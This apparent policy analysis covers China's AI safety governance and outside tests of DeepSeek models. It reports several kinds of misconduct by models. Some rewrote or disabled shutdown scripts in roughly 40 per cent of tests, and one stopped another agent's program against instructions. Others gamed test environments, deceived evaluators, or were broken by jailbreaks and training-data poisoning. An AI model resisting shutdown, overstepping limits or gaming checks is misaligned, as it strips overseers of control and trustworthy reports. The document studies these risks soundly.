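In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision with the user. Xi said at the World AI Conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum* identifies the speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Its commentary adds that it is unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about AI systems developing the wrong goals, and that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

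TC260's yearly frameworks are more explicit. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent and then seeks power, and a new principle of preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. DeepSeek's success is a plausible reason for the concern about open models, because with R1 a Chinese open model had become one of the best in the world.

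TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the government released on 14 September 2026, describes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

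Two years earlier, TC260 had treated loss of control as something nobody could rule out. It now had incidents to cite, and this is the clearest increase in official attention to a frontier risk since R1. TC260 attributes the new version to the past year's industry-wide advances in agents, automated cyberattacks and self-improving AI. It still calls innovation the "first priority", and the framework is still guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said of the previous version that the CAC was using these updates to keep its influence without rushing to make new binding rules.

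### Open weights and export controls

Framework 3.0 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), DeepSeek's competitor Z.ai conceded in August 2026 that the objection to open models applied to its own GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking abilities.

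The government's most forceful moves on open weights have come through trade policy. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes them as protecting tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), officials described the wider revision, which also covers biomedicine and solar power, as routine.

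The draft exempts foreign use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but covers transfer of the technology itself, including deployment on servers abroad. Days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This is the closest thing to an official ruling on DeepSeek's open releases, and it suggests Beijing wants to supervise them rather than end them. The report does not mention any safety test as part of the registration.

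The Chinese government could still restrict open weights on safety grounds. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that it may introduce different rules for different tiers of model. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, had proposed such a system earlier in 2026, along with a permanent centre to assess open models. Their top tier would cover highly capable models that pose serious threats if used maliciously. Under a similar scheme, DeepSeek's exemption would shrink as its models became more capable.

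### Two explanations of the period after R1

Singer and Sheehan's cycle of control and growth fits the years before R1 well. From 2020 to 2022, when the economy was growing and Chinese AI looked strong, the state cracked down on technology companies. It relented after ChatGPT exposed a gap in late 2022 and growth slowed. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring generative AI companies to guarantee that their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. By July it had softened the rules under pressure from scholars and companies. R1 then restored technological confidence while the economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan expected stricter control if the economy recovered, and a harder choice if it did not.

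Concordia AI relies much less on DeepSeek in its interpretation. In early 2025 it saw officials carrying out the Third Plenum decision step by step, and expected "a trajectory toward more concrete measures". TC260's increasingly specific frameworks support that expectation. The interpretation explains less well why some rules became milder. For example, the final text of the April 2026 regulation on AI companions dropped a requirement that a person take over when a user is in danger. Concordia AI attributes this to what companies could realistically implement, which is close to Singer and Sheehan's point about growth.

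Singer and Sheehan's theory better fits the pressure on DeepSeek's staff and the export controls. But the fit is weak evidence, because the theory can explain either tightening or leniency when confidence and the economy push policy in opposite directions, as they do here. More control also doesn't necessarily mean more safety. Singer and Sheehan suggest that companies that once had wide latitude on frontier safety may now hesitate to depart from the Party's unspoken norms, in which case DeepSeek's success could have made Chinese labs more obedient without making them more careful. If Beijing introduced binding rules on frontier risks while the economy was still weak, that would favor Concordia AI's account, which allows for such rules, over Singer and Sheehan's, which suggests Beijing would wait.

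## What tests of DeepSeek's models found

DeepSeek's newer models are safer than its older ones in ordinary use. But attackers can still get past their safeguards, and in some tests the models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Much of the evidence comes from Concordia AI, which began publishing regular test scores in November 2025, ten months after R1 came out.

### How Concordia AI scores risk

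Concordia AI publishes AI models' test scores on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. At launch, the platform covered 50 models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Concordia AI uses benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) to test each model on cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

Some benchmarks measure how much a model could help with something dangerous. WMDP-Cyber tests knowledge that is useful in a cyberattack, and BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Other benchmarks measure safeguards. SOSBench measures how often a model refuses harmful scientific requests, and StrongReject tests a model against 31 kinds of jailbreak, which are tricks for getting it to answer requests it should refuse. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, Concordia AI also uses an honesty test called MASK, because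 a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or plans.

The Risk Index combines a model's capability in one area with the strength of its safeguards there. Greater capability raises the index, and stronger safeguards lower it. A simplified formula, which is not Concordia AI's own, shows how this works:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

Suppose model A scores 40 for capability and 60 for safety. Its risk is 40 × 0.4, or 16. Model B comes out a year later with the same safety score but a capability score of 60. Its risk is 60 × 0.4, or 24, which is 50 per cent higher. To reduce the risk to 16, B's developer would have to raise its safety score to about 73. A safety score of 80 would reduce the risk to 12, lower than A's.

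### DeepSeek's early spike and later decline

Concordia AI's first monitoring report found that the highest risk index any model had reached rose in all four areas over the previous year: by 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. This measure tracks only the riskiest model so far, so it can never fall, and a single careless release can raise it. The increases therefore do not show that the average model became more dangerous.

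Growing capability probably explains much of the rise. The best score on WMDP-Cyber rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, and the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Reasoning models such as R1 were far more capable than other models but had roughly the same safety scores.

DeepSeek's index spiked early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. Since a company's new models are rarely less capable than its old ones, the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek improved its safeguards. That would fit its promise in December 2024 to test models before release. But scores for Alibaba's Qwen models and MiniMax's models rose and fell in the same way, so the cause may be something the companies shared, such as Chinese regulation or better training methods. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored low throughout. Concordia AI did not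 report a similar decline for DeepSeek in loss of control.

The next year's results were similar for the industry as a whole. Concordia AI headlined its report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, with the finding that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. On 19 July it launched version 2.0 of the platform, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI did not single out DeepSeek in either headline.

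The severalfold rise is hard to compare with the increases of 2025 because it came with a new version of the platform. New benchmarks or a new scale could account for part of the rise, as could real progress in automated cyberattacks, which TC260 cited two months later as a reason for its new framework. Comparisons are safest between models that Concordia AI scored under the same version.

### Why a fixed threshold gives a calmer picture

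In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab found that none of the models it had tested, including DeepSeek's, had crossed its early-warning line for cyber offence. Concordia AI reported record risks four months later. Concordia AI's staff also contributed to Shanghai AI Lab's work, and the early-warning lines come from the framework the two organisations wrote together.

The lab uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark danger it considers intolerable. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with routine precautions. Past the yellow line, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control access to the model, and past the red line it should suspend work on the model. The lab considers what the model can do, where people will use it and who might misuse it.

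This result is consistent with Concordia AI's. If the yellow line in the invented example stood at 50, model B could score a record 24 and still be less than halfway to the line. An index shows whether risk is rising, but not how close a model is to causing serious damage. A fixed line marks the point at which a model is dangerous enough to need new precautions, so two models can both be in the lab's green zone even if one is twice as dangerous as the other.

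Results also depend on the choice of test, because a model can know a lot about cyberattacks and still be bad at carrying them out. Shanghai AI Lab and two partner institutions built a more realistic test, PACEbench, and tried it on seven frontier models. Concordia AI reported in its newsletter that the models could exploit some single weaknesses but did much worse against networks of several machines. None got past real defences such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

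In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab published a new edition of its assessment with 17 more complex PACEbench scenarios. It also tested agents that expand their own memory and tools. In another experiment, the lab found that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data could make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects. This is a particular concern for open-weight models like DeepSeek's, because people who retrain them on carelessly chosen data could make them dishonest by accident.

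### Chinese state bodies test DeepSeek

Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, tested DeepSeek's models in Chinese soon after R1 appeared. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (February 2025), they described the models as "reshaping the global AI landscape" but also as having significant safety problems. This is some of the most direct evidence that DeepSeek's fame drew attention to safety within China, though the attention came from engineers at a state company rather than policymakers.

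In November 2025, CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It warned that such models could enable large cyberattacks that run without human involvement. The tests covered malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

The models did worst when the testers asked for code in ordinary language. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of the time when faced with advanced prompt attacks. When the testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted in 53.7 per cent of cases.

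Concordia AI does not break the ratings down by company, so DeepSeek could have made the safest model, both of the high-risk ones, or none of these. The tests are more informative about CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, which published unflattering results about three of China's best-known AI developers. The tests covered cyberattacks rather than political content. This is the kind of work that critics of Chinese safety testing say is missing, although CAICT gave loss of control a fairly low priority in the report it released at the same time.

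*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, reports that CAICT started another round of tests in 2026. The same issue summarises an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who explained that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. They depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". CAICT's tests therefore supplement voluntary testing by companies, and a poor result does not automatically keep a model off the market.

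### The V4 Pro assessment

The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, published in November 2026, examines a single model, V4 Pro 0813, in much more depth. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the assessment runs to 84 pages and covers 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. Concordia AI compared the model, which came out on 13 August, with its April version and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

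Concordia AI concluded that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas it tested. It was most concerned about cyberattacks and biology.

| Area | Main concern | Main limit or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit software flaws | Cannot complete an attack on a live target alone |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may help with laboratory problems and with interpreting DNA | No proof that it could help with every step of making a weapon |
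| Chemistry | Has substantial knowledge | Trails the best models in reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Manipulation | Avoids persuasion on harmful topics less than other models do | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's |
| Loss of control | Sometimes rewrites scripts meant to shut it down | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

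Concordia AI found that safety had improved substantially since April, but jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, extra protections around the model, raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most in biology. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

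DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for this work, which may have softened Concordia AI's judgement. But Concordia AI still published the same basic criticism as FAR.AI, an American research group that had no such contract. FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

### Resisting shutdown

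Without guardrails, V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases to avoid being turned off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found similar behaviour in another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), that model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after being warned of imminent shutdown. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent.

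Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, though in November it worked with Tencent, a DeepSeek competitor, to test Tencent's Hy4 model. The two groups tested different models, so the similarity of their results, 40 and 39 per cent, may be a coincidence. But in both tests, recent DeepSeek models sometimes disabled the controls that people would use to stop them.

The fall from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and did not have a fixed aim of staying on. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". If that is the cause, a clear instruction would prevent most cases. But in a long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere.

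Both groups also found that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently on its shutdown-resistance benchmark and advised caution in interpreting the results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might disable a shutdown script because it treats the situation as a puzzle with no consequences. The rate in everyday use could therefore be higher or lower than 40 per cent.

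Concordia AI noticed related behavior in V4 Pro, which sometimes tried to search for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, although it found few shortcuts. DeepSeek described similar loophole-seeking in its own paper that September. The tests support DeepSeek's view that the problem is real, but they do not show whether its remedies work.

### After the weights are public

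In the first monitoring report, Concordia AI found that open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones, with weaker results in biology. But such scores measure a model's safety before anyone has weakened its safeguards.

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through an online interface, without access to its inner workings. These tests can show how the model responds to clever prompts, but not what it would do after a skilled user retrained it. In the invented example, removing all of model B's safeguards would raise its risk from 24 to 60 without making it more capable. So for open-weight models, the capability score is a better guide to the worst case than the Risk Index. It is therefore reassuring that V4 Pro is behind the best models, as long as DeepSeek does not catch up.

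Even capability scores are only a rough guide to real harm. Troubleshooting a laboratory procedure on a benchmark is much easier than making a biological weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. But a model that can't run a whole cyberattack alone may still enable a criminal to carry one out by helping with the hardest step.

These scores don't show why DeepSeek's models became safer. The company may have been keeping its promises, complying with regulations or trying to win business customers. The scores also can't show whether the state wanted safer models. DeepSeek's decision to pay for outside testing is better evidence of its intentions, but other companies were doing the same. Tencent, for example, had Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, test Hy4 before its release.
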